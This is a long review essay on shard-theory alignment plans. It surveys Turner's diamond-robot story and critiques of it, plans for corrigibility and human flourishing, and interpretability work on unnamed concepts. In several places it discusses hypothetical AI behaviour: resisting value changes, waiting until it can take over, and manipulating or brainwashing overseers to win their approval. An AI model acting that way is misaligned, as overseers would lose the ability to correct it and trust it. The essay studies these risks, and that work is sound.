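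Soares next objected that any diamond goal that did form would break up into correlates, such as glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, and being close to diamonds rather than there being diamonds. Turner asked why he wrote "rather than" instead of "in addition to". Among the game-playing agents, the correlate replaced the goal in CoinRun, while both had an influence in the maze network. So a goal can survive alongside its correlates, but designers cannot assume that it will. The experiments that moved the coin give some support to Turner's prediction that simple interventions would help.

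The most serious objection concerns reflection. Soares argued that what the shards become depends heavily on how the agent resolves its internal conflicts, and that the most strongly felt value need not win. Someone might greatly enjoy mocking a rival group but feel slightly uneasy about it, and on reflection side with the unease. He saw nothing in Turner's story to show that an agent with a few diamond-related shards and many others would settle on diamonds.

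Turner answered that an agent motivated mostly by diamonds will protect that motivation. He considered this argument strong but thought it needed more work, such as a mathematical theory of coalitions between values. On the mocking example, he replied that the enjoyment loses because other, more reflective shards oppose it directly. He argued that a shard for power or for making staples only competes with the diamond shard for materials, so the shards could trade, with some comets going to staples and others to diamonds.

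Whether trade saves the diamonds depends on how the agent combines its values. Suppose its final preferences give diamond a weight of 0.6 and glitter a weight of 0.1, and a unit of glitter takes a hundredth of the resources that a unit of diamond does. If the agent adds up the two values, a unit of resources yields 0.6 when spent on diamond and 10 when spent on glitter, so it makes only glitter. Soares predicted this outcome, a universe full of something that isn't diamond. If the shards instead divide the resources in proportion to their weights, diamond gets 86%. Turner expected something like this, but his story doesn't show that it would happen.

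His answer also assumes that the diamond-shard is active while the agent reflects. One commenter on Soares's critique treated reflection as a context like any other, in which designers could reward the agent for concluding that it wants more diamonds, but was unsure how far training on mazes would activate the diamond-shard during reflection. Another thought that shards for science or for power would have the advantage, because they are closer to the planning machinery that first does the reflecting. Soares's objection stands on this point, because shard theory itself defines a shard as active only in certain contexts, which is a reason to doubt that the diamond-shard's strength in front of a diamond carries over to reflection.

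### Too little updating or too much

Turner wants training to shape the robot's values until they are right, and then wants the robot to stop them from changing. Byrnes's essay examines what can go wrong before and after that point. He imagines a future AI that works somewhat like a brain, with one process that learns how the world works and another that adjusts its desires to match a reward function. If someone tells you the capital of Uganda, the first process changes your beliefs but not your desires. If you try a new activity and love it, the second gives you a new desire.

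The longer the second process runs, the more closely the AI's desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes. An AI rewarded for positive human feedback would eventually find it appealing to force people to give that feedback. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, and Wentworth's shard for the rating process is an example. Turning the process off at some point avoids this but creates the opposite problem, under-sculpting, in which the AI keeps whatever desires it had at that point. Byrnes cites Turner's story as a case in which the AI itself turns the process off.

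Byrnes rates path dependence as the lesser danger of stopping early. Which desires the AI locks in may depend on its training environment or even on the random numbers it started from, so its behavior is hard to predict. If the AI froze its values while "approach shiny things" was still an easier rule to follow than "approach diamonds", it would pursue shiny things forever. Byrnes considers this freezing a very strong default but not a certainty, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they get older.

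He sees concept extrapolation as the major danger. A concept is a loose bundle of associations that keeps shifting as the learner finds out more, so a desire fixed to a concept is built on "shifting sand". A new technology may produce something that fits some of the associations very well and others badly. The AI then has to extend the concept, and if its desires no longer update, reward won't correct the result. Controlling the learning rate can't prevent this, because the concept itself changes and the desire stays attached to it.

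Some researchers hope to find concepts precise enough to survive any further learning and reflection. Byrnes knows of none that is precise in every future the AI could bring about, safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and also useful for protecting society from other AIs. Diamond is fairly precise, since a rule about carbon bonds leaves little to interpret, but Turner's own story shows how unsafe it is to pursue single-mindedly. The robot isn't given that rule, however. It learns its concept of diamond from footage, text and a few hundred approaches to diamonds, and that concept is as much a bundle of associations as any other.

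Byrnes's argument applies only partly to Turner's robot. He assumes that beliefs and desires are separate parts of the system, while Turner's policy gradients adjust one network in which the two may be hard to tell apart. If the rewards stopped, learning from prediction could still change the concepts that the shards depend on, and stopping that learning too would leave the robot unable to learn. Byrnes offers no solution, and he doubts that stopping all desire updates after a set time would work. He thinks it is worth considering ways to allow some updates and block others. For the diamond robot, that might mean letting rewards change its values only when a laboratory has tested the stone.

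## Plans that aim at human values instead of diamonds

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner acknowledged that simplifying human values to diamonds "wasn't trivial". He expected similar stories about human values to be harder to tell, but still possible.

Each of the four assumptions has to cover more when the target is human welfare. A robot that is supposed to be good for people needs concepts such as health, consent and harm, whereas the diamond robot needs a concept of only one kind of stone. Its rewards also have to come from someone who can judge whether an outcome was good. And people may change, for example by editing their genes or copying their minds, while diamond will have the same crystal structure in a thousand years.

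Turner also wanted more than one value. He described the human counterpart of his diamond agent as an AI that really helps people "among other goals", not as a perfect maximizer of human values. Such an agent depends on several concepts. If it needs ten, and each independently has a 90% chance of forming properly, the chance that all ten do is only 35%, but the chance that at least seven do is 99%. The plan's chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether a good future needs every human value or only most of them, which Turner and Wentworth had already disagreed about.

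### Rewarding an agent for corrigibility

In *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022), the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa wrote down a plan so that he and David Udell could look for ways it might fail. The plan aims to make AI systems corrigible, meaning that they let people modify them and may actively help. The designers would first experiment with current reinforcement learning models to measure how the reward schedule affects what they learn. They would use those measurements to build the strongest corrigibility shards they can in more powerful models, then scale these models up to superintelligence and let their habits settle into stable values.

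As in the diamond story, reward attaches the motivation, so the plan works only if reward can pick out corrigibility. Udell listed this as one of the plan's requirements. Kwa noted that Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagree about whether reward can do this.

If the agent has no concept of accepting correction, the rewards will strengthen something else. Suppose designers reward it for stopping whenever an engineer presses a pause button. It might learn to stop when the button lights up, and then have no reason to accept a spoken order or an edit to its weights. Or it might learn to obey whoever holds the button.

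Kwa described several ways the plan could fail even if a corrigibility shard formed. The shard might respond only to observations that stop occurring in new situations, or it might lose influence as shards with other goals get smarter. A shard that doesn't protect its goals will also lose them, but a corrigible system is supposed to accept changes. The shard would have to resist changes from the agent's other shards and accept them from people, whereas a diamond-shard can resist both. The agent therefore also needs a concept of who is making the change.

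Too much corrigibility could also be a problem. Kwa imagined an agent in which some shards pursue a goal and others reject any plan that works against people. As the agent's planning became more powerful, the second group would accept a shrinking share of its plans, and the agent might end up doing nothing useful.

A commenter, apparently Turner, objected to the idea that designers have to point to corrigibility. He compared it to claiming that an AI can naturally like yellow cubes only if someone gets a pointer to "liking yellow cubes" into its goals. He said he was thinking instead about the "spreads of values" he might hope to get into an AI. His point is fair for the shard itself, because an agent can have a shard without representing it. But a shard for liking yellow cubes still needs a concept of yellow cubes, and a shard for accepting correction needs a concept of correction or something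 close to it.

*The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* describes a related plan that has weaker requirements for the concept. Designers instill a target value such as corrigibility or niceness in a powerful language model, and researchers then work with that model on the rest of the alignment problem. The value has to hold up while the researchers use the model, but not necessarily through a long period of self-improvement.

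### Editing what the agent likes

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, proposed directly setting the motivation of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly anything a person can. He had in mind an AGI that works like a brain, where one part produces thoughts and another, the value function, scores how appealing each thought is.

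Byrnes's analogy is a person who hears someone they greatly admire say that the moon is awesome. The concept "the moon" becomes appealing to them, and so do thoughts that involve it. They might start collecting moon-themed trading cards or volunteer for a lunar mission, and they would strongly oppose a villain who planned to blow up the moon. Byrnes suggested doing the same with "human flourishing". Designers would take an AI that has seen a lot of human language, find the internal activity that goes with this concept, and give it an extremely high score. They might also set the score of everything else to zero.

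This plan avoids the problem of an unnamed concept receiving most of the reward, because concepts don't compete for credit. But the designers have to find the right concept themselves. One method is to record which parts of the network are active when someone in a video says "human flourishing". Byrnes recognized that this method might instead pick out the concept "person saying 'human flourishing' in a YouTube video".

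Suppose, for example, that the designers give the pattern they found a score of 10 and everything else a score of 0, and that a thought's appeal to the AI is the average score of its parts. The thought of opening a clinic activates the pattern weakly, so the pattern makes up 30% of the thought, which scores 3. The thought of filming actors who praise human flourishing activates it strongly, so the pattern makes up 60% of the thought. That thought scores 6, so the AI would rather make the film.

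Byrnes therefore wanted designers to check when the pattern is active and what it connects to before they edit its score. He thought it was especially important for the AI to distinguish the real world from videos, which might require some training with a robot body.

When designers make the edit, the AI also has to be smart enough to have the concept, but not yet able to undermine them or hide its thoughts. Byrnes hoped there would be such a period but admitted he didn't know how to guarantee it. If designers made the edit too early, they would probably still find some pattern that responds to the words. The edit would appear to work even if the AI had learned only the sound of the phrase.

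Byrnes avoided Kwa's target because of what he called the first-person problem. To find the activity that goes with "I am being corrigible and helpful", designers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and they can't tell from its actions whether it is sincere or pretending. By contrast, the AI can learn about human flourishing by watching people. Byrnes also rejected coherent extrapolated volition as a target, Yudkowsky's term for roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. He couldn't say what that would look like in practice, so he doubted that an AI could match situations against it.

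By the end of 2025 Byrnes was less hopeful. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of the year, he wrote that the plan has "severe issues" that might not be solvable. His main concern was that designers instill a desire once, while the AI keeps learning and extending its concepts afterward. He was also uneasy about a kind of motivation that no existing agent has.

Byrnes's alternative is to give the AI a reward function inspired by human social instincts, such as compassion. The designers don't have to find a concept of flourishing, because the AI would form its own social values under those rewards, as children do. This is close to Pope's idea of copying the process that forms human values. But Byrnes thought this approach had severe problems too. Human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives in a human society where no one is too powerful.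 He returned to the approach in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where he assumes that efforts to pause AI development have already failed.

### Stating the goal in words

In November 2023, Seth Herd recommended Byrnes's original plan in *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*. The "tax" is the extra resources needed to make a system safe as well as capable. Herd also recommended his own plan for language model agents, which are systems that repeatedly prompt a language model to plan and act. The designers write the goal in ordinary language, and the agent keeps prompting itself to pursue it.

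He considered this similar to John Wentworth's proposal to "retarget the search". If training produces a system that searches for ways to reach a goal, Wentworth would use interpretability tools to find where the system represents its goal, then point the search at the system's representation of what people want.

All three plans use the agent's own knowledge to define the goal. Herd noted that under Byrnes's plan the system would value human flourishing "at least as it understands it". A language model will have some understanding of almost any phrase people use, so Herd's plan is more likely to fail because the model's concept of flourishing differs from ours, or because the model has a good concept and doesn't act on it, than because it has no such concept. A written goal influences an agent only because earlier training taught the model to follow instructions, so the attachment assumption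 still applies, but to that earlier training.

A written goal does have the advantage that people can read and change it. Herd also wanted separate copies of the model to review the agent's plans, partly because a language model sometimes starts playing a hostile character. If this is rare, the other copies will detect it. They are much less likely to detect a misunderstanding of "flourishing", since every copy has the same one.

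One critic argued that natural abstractions don't carry over between different levels of intelligence. Bees and people both have a concept of distance, for example, but bees have no concept of electrical resistance. This shows that a simpler mind can lack one of our concepts, but it's less clear that a more capable mind would, especially if it learned from human text. It would be more likely to have our concepts along with others that we lack, and the question would be which of them guide its decisions.

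Herd thought these plans would align an AI loosely at first, but left open whether that alignment would survive in a system that keeps learning and can modify itself. Turner's diamond story had convinced him that reflection would protect a single, well-defined, dominant goal, but he thought the argument didn't apply to several goals at once. If Herd is right, Turner's strongest argument for stability doesn't cover the range of values Turner wanted in the human-values version of his plan.

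Two weeks later Herd published a follow-up arguing for corrigibility, or DWIM ("do what I mean"), as an AI's primary goal. An AI with that goal needs a good understanding of what a particular person means but doesn't need its own account of human welfare. He later wrote in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that "we are in need of better plans for alignment".

### Whether niceness would form

Some of shard theory's supporters hoped that training an AI among people, and rewarding it for treating them well, would make it care about them. Nate Soares argued against this in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). Human kindness evolved because it helped our ancestors form alliances and have more children. But a mind could get the same benefits from a reputation for honesty, from being easy for others to read, or from merging with its allies.

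Soares also thought that human kindness depends on many details that could have been different, such as how much of another person's goals we adopt, how long our patience lasts, and which kinds of cheating bother us. If a very different mind filled in these details its own way, we might not recognize the result as kindness.

He gave empathy as an example. People may understand others using the same mental processes they use to understand themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can itself be painful. An AI might have nothing corresponding to pain, or might represent people in a completely different format from the one it uses for itself. It could then predict human suffering accurately without being moved by it.

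Reflection could also remove any niceness that formed. Soares imagined an AI that is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. When it notices this inconsistency, it could extend its niceness to people it can't see or drop it altogether. It might also conclude from game theory that other strategies work just as well.

Soares's point about details looks weaker now that language models have improved. Text contains a great deal about how kindness works, including how patience runs out and what counts as cheating, so a model could probably learn most of those details. Better text prediction doesn't answer his argument about empathy, which was that an AI could understand kindness perfectly well and still not be kind.

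Turner replied under *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that it would make more sense to call niceness and the other shards "contingent" than "unnatural". Soares had already written that human niceness is very contingent on our ancestors' environment and on how our brains work, so the two disagreed less than this suggests. They disagreed mainly about how closely designers would have to reproduce the conditions that make people nice. Designers have a reasonable chance of finding a training method that works if many kinds would, but probably not if it takes something like a human brain and a human childhood.

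Byrnes objected to the evolutionary part of the argument. Shard theory compares training an AI to one person's learning over a lifetime, so the way evolution produced kindness is less relevant. But people are born with evolved social instincts, and Byrnes thought designers needed to understand them, though he didn't want to copy them exactly.

The dispute continued after 2022, and Soares wrote several more posts on the subject, according to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*. Christiano found it "pretty plausible" that AI would be at least somewhat nice to people, as people are somewhat nice to animals. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because people who are fond of animals also farm them by the billion. The bad-advice experiments suggest that training can strengthen a broad character, perhaps a kind one as easily as a malicious one, but they don't show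 whether a kind character would survive the reflection Soares described.

### Curriculum, reward and timing

In January 2023 the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argued that shard theorists had left the most important choices open. His post, *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*, describes an AI trained in the same order as the diamond robot, but with rewards its designers think match goodness.

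The designers must first choose the curriculum, which is the sequence of situations the AI trains in. If the situations are too simple, the AI can do well with rules that don't refer to people. If they become complicated too quickly, it may settle for rules that are better than nothing but not what anyone intended. Steiner compared this to teaching someone chess by having them repeatedly play one of the world's strongest programs and rewarding them for each piece they capture, which would teach them to trade pieces but not to win.

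The designers also have to decide what to reward. They could teach the AI to help individuals or groups, over a day or over decades, and they would have to choose an answer to each ethical dilemma. Steiner didn't think there had to be a single best set of answers, but he thought designers would need a set they had good reason to trust.

The hardest part was timing when the AI starts to protect its own values. If it starts too early, it will lock in simple goals that nobody wants, and if it starts too late, it will already have learned to exploit mistakes in the rewards. Steiner asked how designers would know the right moment and how they would make the AI start then.

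Turner replied that he had already raised many of these questions in the diamond story, and he doubted there was a single narrow range of settings between two bad extremes. He thought it quite plausible that shard theory wouldn't need much more work, "because value formation really is that easy / robust". In that case, most reasonable choices would lead to an agent with many values, including some that involve caring about people.

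Steiner asked how anyone would learn that this was true. Turner answered that it could be true without anyone having good reason to be confident of it. He added that he describes his own position as "It is not known to me that I know how to solve alignment", rather than saying that he doesn't know how to solve it.

Steiner accepted the distinction but thought it didn't help in practice, because a plan is only robust to a certain range of choices. Which choices designers make depends on how well they understand the problem. With a textbook from the future, they might see which choices mattered and find the rest easy. Without it, they would probably get several important choices wrong, and each mistake would lower the chance of success.

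Steiner's question matters more to anyone deciding whether to train such a system. Experiments can begin to answer it, and both men wanted researchers to study how different curricula affect what agents learn in simple environments. The early results are mixed. The maze agents needed much more varied training than the CoinRun agents to become robust, even though both games were simple and only a single object had moved in each.

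Another reader, a self-described "big shard-alignment fan", thought that almost any set of human-friendly values would be enough to stop an AI from killing everyone, and that developers could work out the details along the way. The reader worried more that good shards might interact in harmful ways. Steiner asked why anyone should expect individual shards to generalize well if a group of them could generalize that badly.

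### Diamonds, flourishing and an overseer's wishes

People have words for all three kinds of target in these plans, so each is a human-legible concept. They differ in how easily designers can separate them from something else:

| Target | Easily confused with | A case that separates them | Who can judge the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Things that look like diamonds | A moissanite ring | A laboratory |
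| Human flourishing | People who look or sound happy | A cheerful person whose life is going badly | People who know them well, and who may disagree |
| What my overseer wants | What my overseer rewards | An answer the overseer likes but would reject if they knew more | Someone better informed than the overseer |

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives less support to "flourishing" than to "diamond". For a yes-or-no question with even odds, the theorem's guarantee applies only if a single part of the system indicates the right answer at least about 89% of the time, even when the parts are otherwise independent. A grain of a stone easily meets this standard, but a month of someone's life probably doesn't, because that month could be unusually good or bad.

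The better reason to expect an AI to have a concept of human flourishing is that people write about it constantly. One commenter on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* argued that such abstract concepts could be fairly easy to learn from text alone. But the text also contains centuries of disagreement about what a good life is, and the model has to combine the conflicting views somehow.

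That disagreement matters more than disagreement about diamonds. Turner's idea that clear examples can replace a definition works for diamond, because his story succeeds completely if the universe is full of clear examples. But if an agent's clearest example of flourishing is a group of friends laughing over dinner, a universe full of identical dinners would be terrible. Getting the center of the concept right is not enough, because much of what people value lies in variety and in cases nobody has imagined yet. For example, Byrnes conceded that his AI might stop people from changing themselves into something new, because the result would no longer resemble "human flourishing" closely enough.

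An AI that values "what my overseer wants" avoids this difficulty because it can leave the hard questions to a person, asking when it is unsure. But rewards arrive when the overseer is pleased, so "whatever pleases the overseer" fits the rewards at least as well. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives the example of asking an AI for a plan to align superintelligence. If the AI wants people to be pleased with its answer in the short term, it will try to convince them, whether or not the plan is correct. If it wants them to be pleased in the long term, it has a reason to take over and brainwash them.

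Designers could add contrast cases in which they deliberately mislead the overseer and a better-informed person gives the reward. This would teach the AI not to rely on those tricks, but only the ones the designers had thought of, and contrast cases with sapphires and glass have the same limit. An AI can also persuade its overseer to want something different, a problem that doesn't arise with diamonds. Designers could try to prevent this by rewarding the AI only for what the overseer wanted before the conversation began. The AI would then gain nothing from manipulating the overseer, but it would also have no reason to respect an honest change of mind.

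## What changes if values form around non-human concepts

Suppose Turner's robot finishes training with one dominant shard, based on a concept that people have no word for. Its training record looks perfect because it approached every diamond and left the sapphires and chairs alone. Whether the rest of the plan works depends on what else the concept covers and what the robot becomes able to do.

### A near match

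A value might form around a concept that combines how light splits inside a stone, how quickly the stone warms in a hand and how it sounds on a steel tray. Jewelers don't sort stones this way, but the combination could cover almost every diamond and only a few other crystals that exist only in laboratories. The concept would then be nearly human-legible if judged by what it covers.

In this case Turner's plan works about as he described. The robot learns from the gambles to go for more diamonds, the clearest examples of its concept are diamonds, and when it protects its values it protects diamonds. His simplest safeguard works too. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, he suggests that designers who trust the agent's goal but fear it will overlook some danger can "just tell the AI about that danger". Whatever threatens diamonds also threatens what this robot pursues, so it has a reason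 to heed the warning.

The robot's concept only has to match the human one in situations where the robot acts, but those situations can change. A commenter in a related discussion distinguished situations that the training data implies, even if it doesn't contain them, from situations that have no reason to occur unless someone searches for them, such as a sequence of flashing lights that makes a person enjoy kicking puppies. The robot's concept could be right about everything the data implies and wrong only about situations that take searching to find, but a robot that can design new materials is able to search for them.

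### A late split

The robot's concept of diamond might agree with ours throughout training but differ once the robot has more options. Suppose it wrongly accepts one non-diamond material in a thousand, at random. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1% if the robot can choose among ten such materials, 63% with 1,000, and over 99.99% with 10,000, even though the concept's error rate stays the same. If one of these false diamonds is easier to make than real diamond, a robot that wants a lot of diamonds will probably make that instead.

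The damage also depends on how the robot makes decisions. Lang's *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes two extremes. At one, an agent has a collection of local habits, each leading a step closer to some past reward, and does what fits the moment without considering the outcome. At the other, an agent compares whole plans by their predicted outcomes and cares about only a few kinds of outcome. Lang points out that a small change in those few goals could change the second agent's behavior enormously. A robot with habits would pick up the diamond in front of it, while a robot that compares plans would find the cheap substitute.

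Turner's robot first acts on habit and later chooses by comparing plans, so the mismatch between its concepts and human ones does the least harm while the designers are still watching. Turner also expects that by the time the robot can steal diamonds from people, it will be smart enough to see that stealing them is unwise. It then waits until it can take over, and its behavior until then gives designers little evidence about which materials it would choose.

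A commenter on the natural abstraction hypothesis suggested another way an AI's concepts could diverge from ours late in development. An AI with about human ability, learning from similar data, may find that human concepts are the best approximations available. A more capable AI might replace them, much as physicists replaced classical mechanics with quantum mechanics. If so, researchers studying AI at the human level would see the most reassuring results shortly before the divergence.

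### Diamonds from the outside

In December 2022, a LessWrong post argued that it would be bad for alignment if Wentworth is right about natural abstractions. The post accepted that many kinds of mind could converge on the same concepts, but raised a concern about Wentworth's description of those concepts as the information about a system that still matters far away. From across a room, an iron nail looks long, gray and pointed. A nail made from some mixture of other metals could match its color and weight, and a concept that contains only the distant information would not distinguish the two.

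By this argument, the robot's concept of diamond would contain hardness, shine and density, but not the arrangement of carbon atoms. The designers could look inside the robot, find this concept, confirm that the robot values it and release the robot. The robot would then fill the universe with some material that is just as hard, shiny and dense but easier to make. The post made the same argument about an AI that values happy people, which might create simple programs that talk like happy people but aren't conscious.

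Wentworth liked the distinction between the two hypotheses, but replied that a thing's internal structure can also carry information that is relevant far away. All trees of one species have roughly the same DNA sequence, because they inherited it from common ancestors. The sequence in one tree therefore gives information about trees on another continent, although it is mostly invisible from outside. Biologists also had the concept of this sequence long before they could read it. The same reasoning applies to diamonds, since the carbon atoms in all of them have the same arrangement. Another commenter added that "far away" in Wentworth's theory doesn't have to mean distance in space.

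This answers the argument if the argument is about what natural concepts can contain. It doesn't show that a particular robot's concept contains the atomic structure, especially if the robot learned mostly from video.

Turner reminds readers that his story doesn't aim at a maximizer, but this helps only a little, because a substitute that is easier to make would also tempt an agent that merely wants a lot of diamonds. Another commenter argued that anything that behaves like diamond in every respect is effectively diamond, and that caring about a hidden difference amounts to believing in zombies, the philosophical term for beings that act exactly like people but feel nothing. This is a good reply for diamond, since a substitute would have to perform like diamond on a saw blade, under a heat probe and in an X-ray machine. It is weaker for people, because programs that take less computation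 would only have to match a person in the respects that the AI's concept tracks.

"Hard, shiny and dense" is a description in plain English, so a late split doesn't require an unnamed concept.

### No human counterpart

The robot's concept might be a pattern in how heat, light and people's movements settle around a point over several minutes, rather than a kind of object. Suppose a diamond in the laboratory produces this pattern and a sapphire doesn't, so every reward strengthens decisions that depend on the pattern. This description is only approximate, because the concept has no counterpart in our language.

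The robot still has a shard that plans, competes with other shards and protects itself. But once the robot controls server farms and factories, it may find ways to produce the pattern it values without any diamonds. Nobody could predict what it would build, and people might not be able to tell from the result whether the robot had succeeded. If the designers warned it about a danger to diamonds, it would consider how the danger affected its pattern and protect the pattern.

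| Step in Turner's plan | Near match | Late split | No human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward builds a shard | Works | Works | Works |
| Contrast cases remove rival concepts | Leave only harmless differences | Miss whatever the designers can't yet show the robot | Remove rivals only by luck |
| Gambles teach the robot to want more | More diamonds | More diamonds, then more of the substitute | More of something unknown |
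| The robot protects its values | Protects diamonds | Protects the mistake | Protects the unknown target |
| Designers look inside to check | The label "diamond" is close enough | The label fits every available example | No label fits |

### Which of Chan's theses survive

Most of Chan's nine theses never mention human concepts, so they don't depend on legibility:

| Thesis | If the concepts are non-human |
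|---|---|
| 1. Agents are collections of shards | Survives |
| 2. Shards care about concepts in the world model | Survives, but the concepts aren't ours |
| 3. Active shards push for plans in ways reward has shaped | Survives |
| 4. The reward function is a poor guide to what the agent pursues | Survives, and the guide is poorer still |
| 5. Agent-like shards take control | Survives, but nobody knows what the winner pursues |
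| 6. Values depend on the path of training and little on architecture | The claim about the path survives, the one about architecture is doubtful |
| 7. Designers can reliably shape final values | Fails, except for near matches |
| 8. Goal misgeneralization is not a problem | Fails with thesis 7 |
| 9. Shard theory is a good model of human values | Unaffected |

Lang's division of the theory leads to a similar result. He separates claims that involve shards from claims that don't. The second group includes the claims that the whole course of training determines behavior and that reward is a tool for changing the agent, not a goal for it. None of these requires the agent to share our concepts. Lang brings in human concepts when he explains that researchers should study people because we want AI systems to care about things like "happiness" or "human values".

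Thesis 5 still holds if values form around non-human concepts, but its implications are uncomfortable. Chan describes how a shard that acts strategically can steer the agent away from situations that would activate its rivals. A "be healthy" shard might keep someone away from a candy store, so the candy-shard never gets reinforced and slowly loses influence. A strategic shard that values a non-human concept could weaken a simple diamond-shard in the same way.

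The trouble with Thesis 6 is that different kinds of network may divide up the world differently. Chan's example is small networks that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Researchers found that they represent numbers with waves of particular frequencies. A one-layer transformer used three to five frequencies, while another simple design used up to 50.

The same networks show how hard it is to do what Thesis 7 describes. Transformers that started from different random weights settled on different frequencies, even when they trained on identical data and every update included every example. The training schedule determined what the networks could do, but not which concepts they used to do it. This doesn't matter for clock arithmetic, because people can check every possible sum, but they can't check every object the robot might build.

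Chan breaks Thesis 7 into two steps. Designers first find a reliable map from training schedules to final values, then use it in reverse to choose a schedule for the values they want. If values form around non-human concepts, some of the final values in the map will have no human name, and designers who want an AI that values "diamond" may find no schedule that produces that value. They could still map schedules to behavior in situations they can test, which is useful but much less than the thesis claims.

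Thesis 8 depends on the same map. Shard theorists accept that a reward function will be imperfect and that the agent will learn something different from it. They hope designers can choose the reward so that the two errors cancel out. To do that, designers have to know how the agent's target will differ from the reward, but they can't describe the target if it forms around non-human concepts.

### Checking a concept without a name

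Turner expected interpretability to show early on whether the diamond concept and the diamond-shard had formed. If humans have no name for the robot's concept, the designers could find the wrong feature by searching for "diamond" in the network. They can instead ask which features make the robot approach an object, what else activates those features and what happens when someone changes them.

Sparse autoencoders are good for finding such features because they list features without needing a concept to look for. *Position* (2025) argues that disappointing results with these tools come from tasks that start with a known concept, and that they are much better at discovering unknown ones. Its suggested uses include finding concepts that bias a model's outputs and spurious correlations in models that predict health outcomes. The robot's designers could likewise rank its features by how well they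 predict an approach, before anyone tries to name them.

A feature on a list may still be hard to understand. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) confirmed that researchers could extract meaningful features from language models and use them to make a model emphasize or avoid a subject. But many other features were hard to interpret or fit no human category cleanly, and the paper leaves open whether people could ever understand these. It also argues that researchers should go beyond a plausible description and show that a feature plays the role in the network's computation that the concept plays for people. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) addresses a related problem, that a label may describe when a feature is active but not what it causes. The designers might label a feature "diamond" because diamonds activate it, although it makes the robot stop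 wherever a room is quiet.

Concepts that always occur together are another problem. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) varied how strongly two concepts, such as scientific subject matter and positive sentiment, were correlated in the data used to train sparse autoencoders. Steering the resulting features generally had the expected effect, especially when the two concepts varied independently. When the researchers correlated the past tense with the passive voice instead, autoencoders trained on large collections of ordinary text were far better at recovering the past tense than those trained on the researchers' own data. The robot's designers should therefore build their list of features from much more varied data than its diamond trials, where the unnamed concept and "diamond" may always occur together.

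Steering doesn't require a name for the concept either. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) divides existing methods into those that choose a direction from a ready-made list of features and those that derive one from positive and negative examples of a behavior. With the second kind, the designers could record the robot's internal activity when it approaches an object and when it doesn't, and use the difference as the direction. Subtracting it might stop the approaches even if nobody learned what the robot was seeking. But this would only weaken the motive. To redirect it toward diamonds, the designers would need a direction for diamonds too.

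The same paper proposes a different kind of language model, in which each concept adds an exact amount to the score of every possible next word. Designers could then read and edit a concept's contribution directly. In a robot built this way, designers would know how much an unnamed concept affected each choice, but they would still have to find out which objects activate it.

They could find such objects, like the glass pendant, by running the feature over millions of pictures. This would work much less well for a late split, because no collection of pictures includes materials that don't exist yet.

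### Asking the model what it means

People could also invent a word for the concept. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma, a small language model from Google. They trained only the list of numbers that represents each new word and left the model's existing weights unchanged. One word, for example, stood for single-sentence answers. The model learned it from questions that ended with a request for that kind of answer, paired with suitable replies.

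They did this for seven simple concepts, using 700 questions each, and tested the words on 100 new questions. On average, a new word moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behavior to the behavior in the examples. They then asked Gemma what its new words meant, although nobody had trained it to describe them. To test a description, they put it in place of the word and checked whether it had the same effect. The model's longer descriptions moved it 83% of the way on average, but the first synonym it offered moved it only 25%.

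Some of the descriptions changed the model's behavior but made no sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word, and asking it for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model that had not received the training, cutting its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

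The word for incorrect answers shows a subtler problem. Gemma described these answers as incomplete and incoherent, with truncated sentences and missing words, but didn't mention that they were wrong. Yet its longer descriptions produced answers that scored as more wrong than the training examples. If the robot's designers taught it a word for whatever it approaches, they might get a description that predicts its behavior very well but misleads its readers. A commenter on the natural abstraction hypothesis similarly worried that pressing a model to explain itself would produce simple-sounding summaries that reveal little.

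All seven concepts already had human names, so this part of the study tested new words rather than unnamed concepts. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to testing unnamed concepts in a further experiment, where they taught the model a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would consider more probable. People can define this property by a calculation, but it isn't an everyday concept. Using the word in a prompt could produce such answers, while giving the model a few examples generally failed. People may therefore be able to use some concepts that they can't describe. But the researchers knew how to measure success, and the designers of a robot with an unknown target do not.

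### More human data

A shard theorist can try to avoid the problem by giving the robot more text and recordings of people. *Physics Steering* (2025), which studies a model of physics instead of language, gives a reason to expect this to help. The structure of language already reflects human concepts, and a model can learn that structure directly from text. But the paper notes that complex correlations in text could lead a language model to learn a feature that corresponds to no human concept. Human data therefore makes the robot more likely to have the concept "diamond", but doesn't remove the rival concepts its values could form around instead.

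Training on varied tasks might rule out some of the rival concepts. Chan argues that as training covers more kinds of task, fewer features correlate with reward in all of them. For example, an unnamed concept that depended on the laboratory's lamps would stop correlating with reward once the robot also worked in mines and warehouses. But Chan uses this argument to predict that training will come to favor agents that pursue reward itself, because reward always correlates with itself. In Turner's curriculum, "diamond" would also keep correlating with reward. Broad training could thus replace a strange concept with two familiar ones, "reward" and "diamond", and the designers would want only "diamond".

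This repair probably helps most before the robot surpasses people. Imitation gives it the concepts people use on problems they can solve. If better concepts exist for harder problems, the recordings can't contain them, and the robot will learn them from its own experience.

### Many overlapping shards

Another option is to grow many shards, as Turner preferred, and accept that some will form around strange concepts. A shard that formed around the human concept might then weigh against a plan to make an easy substitute.

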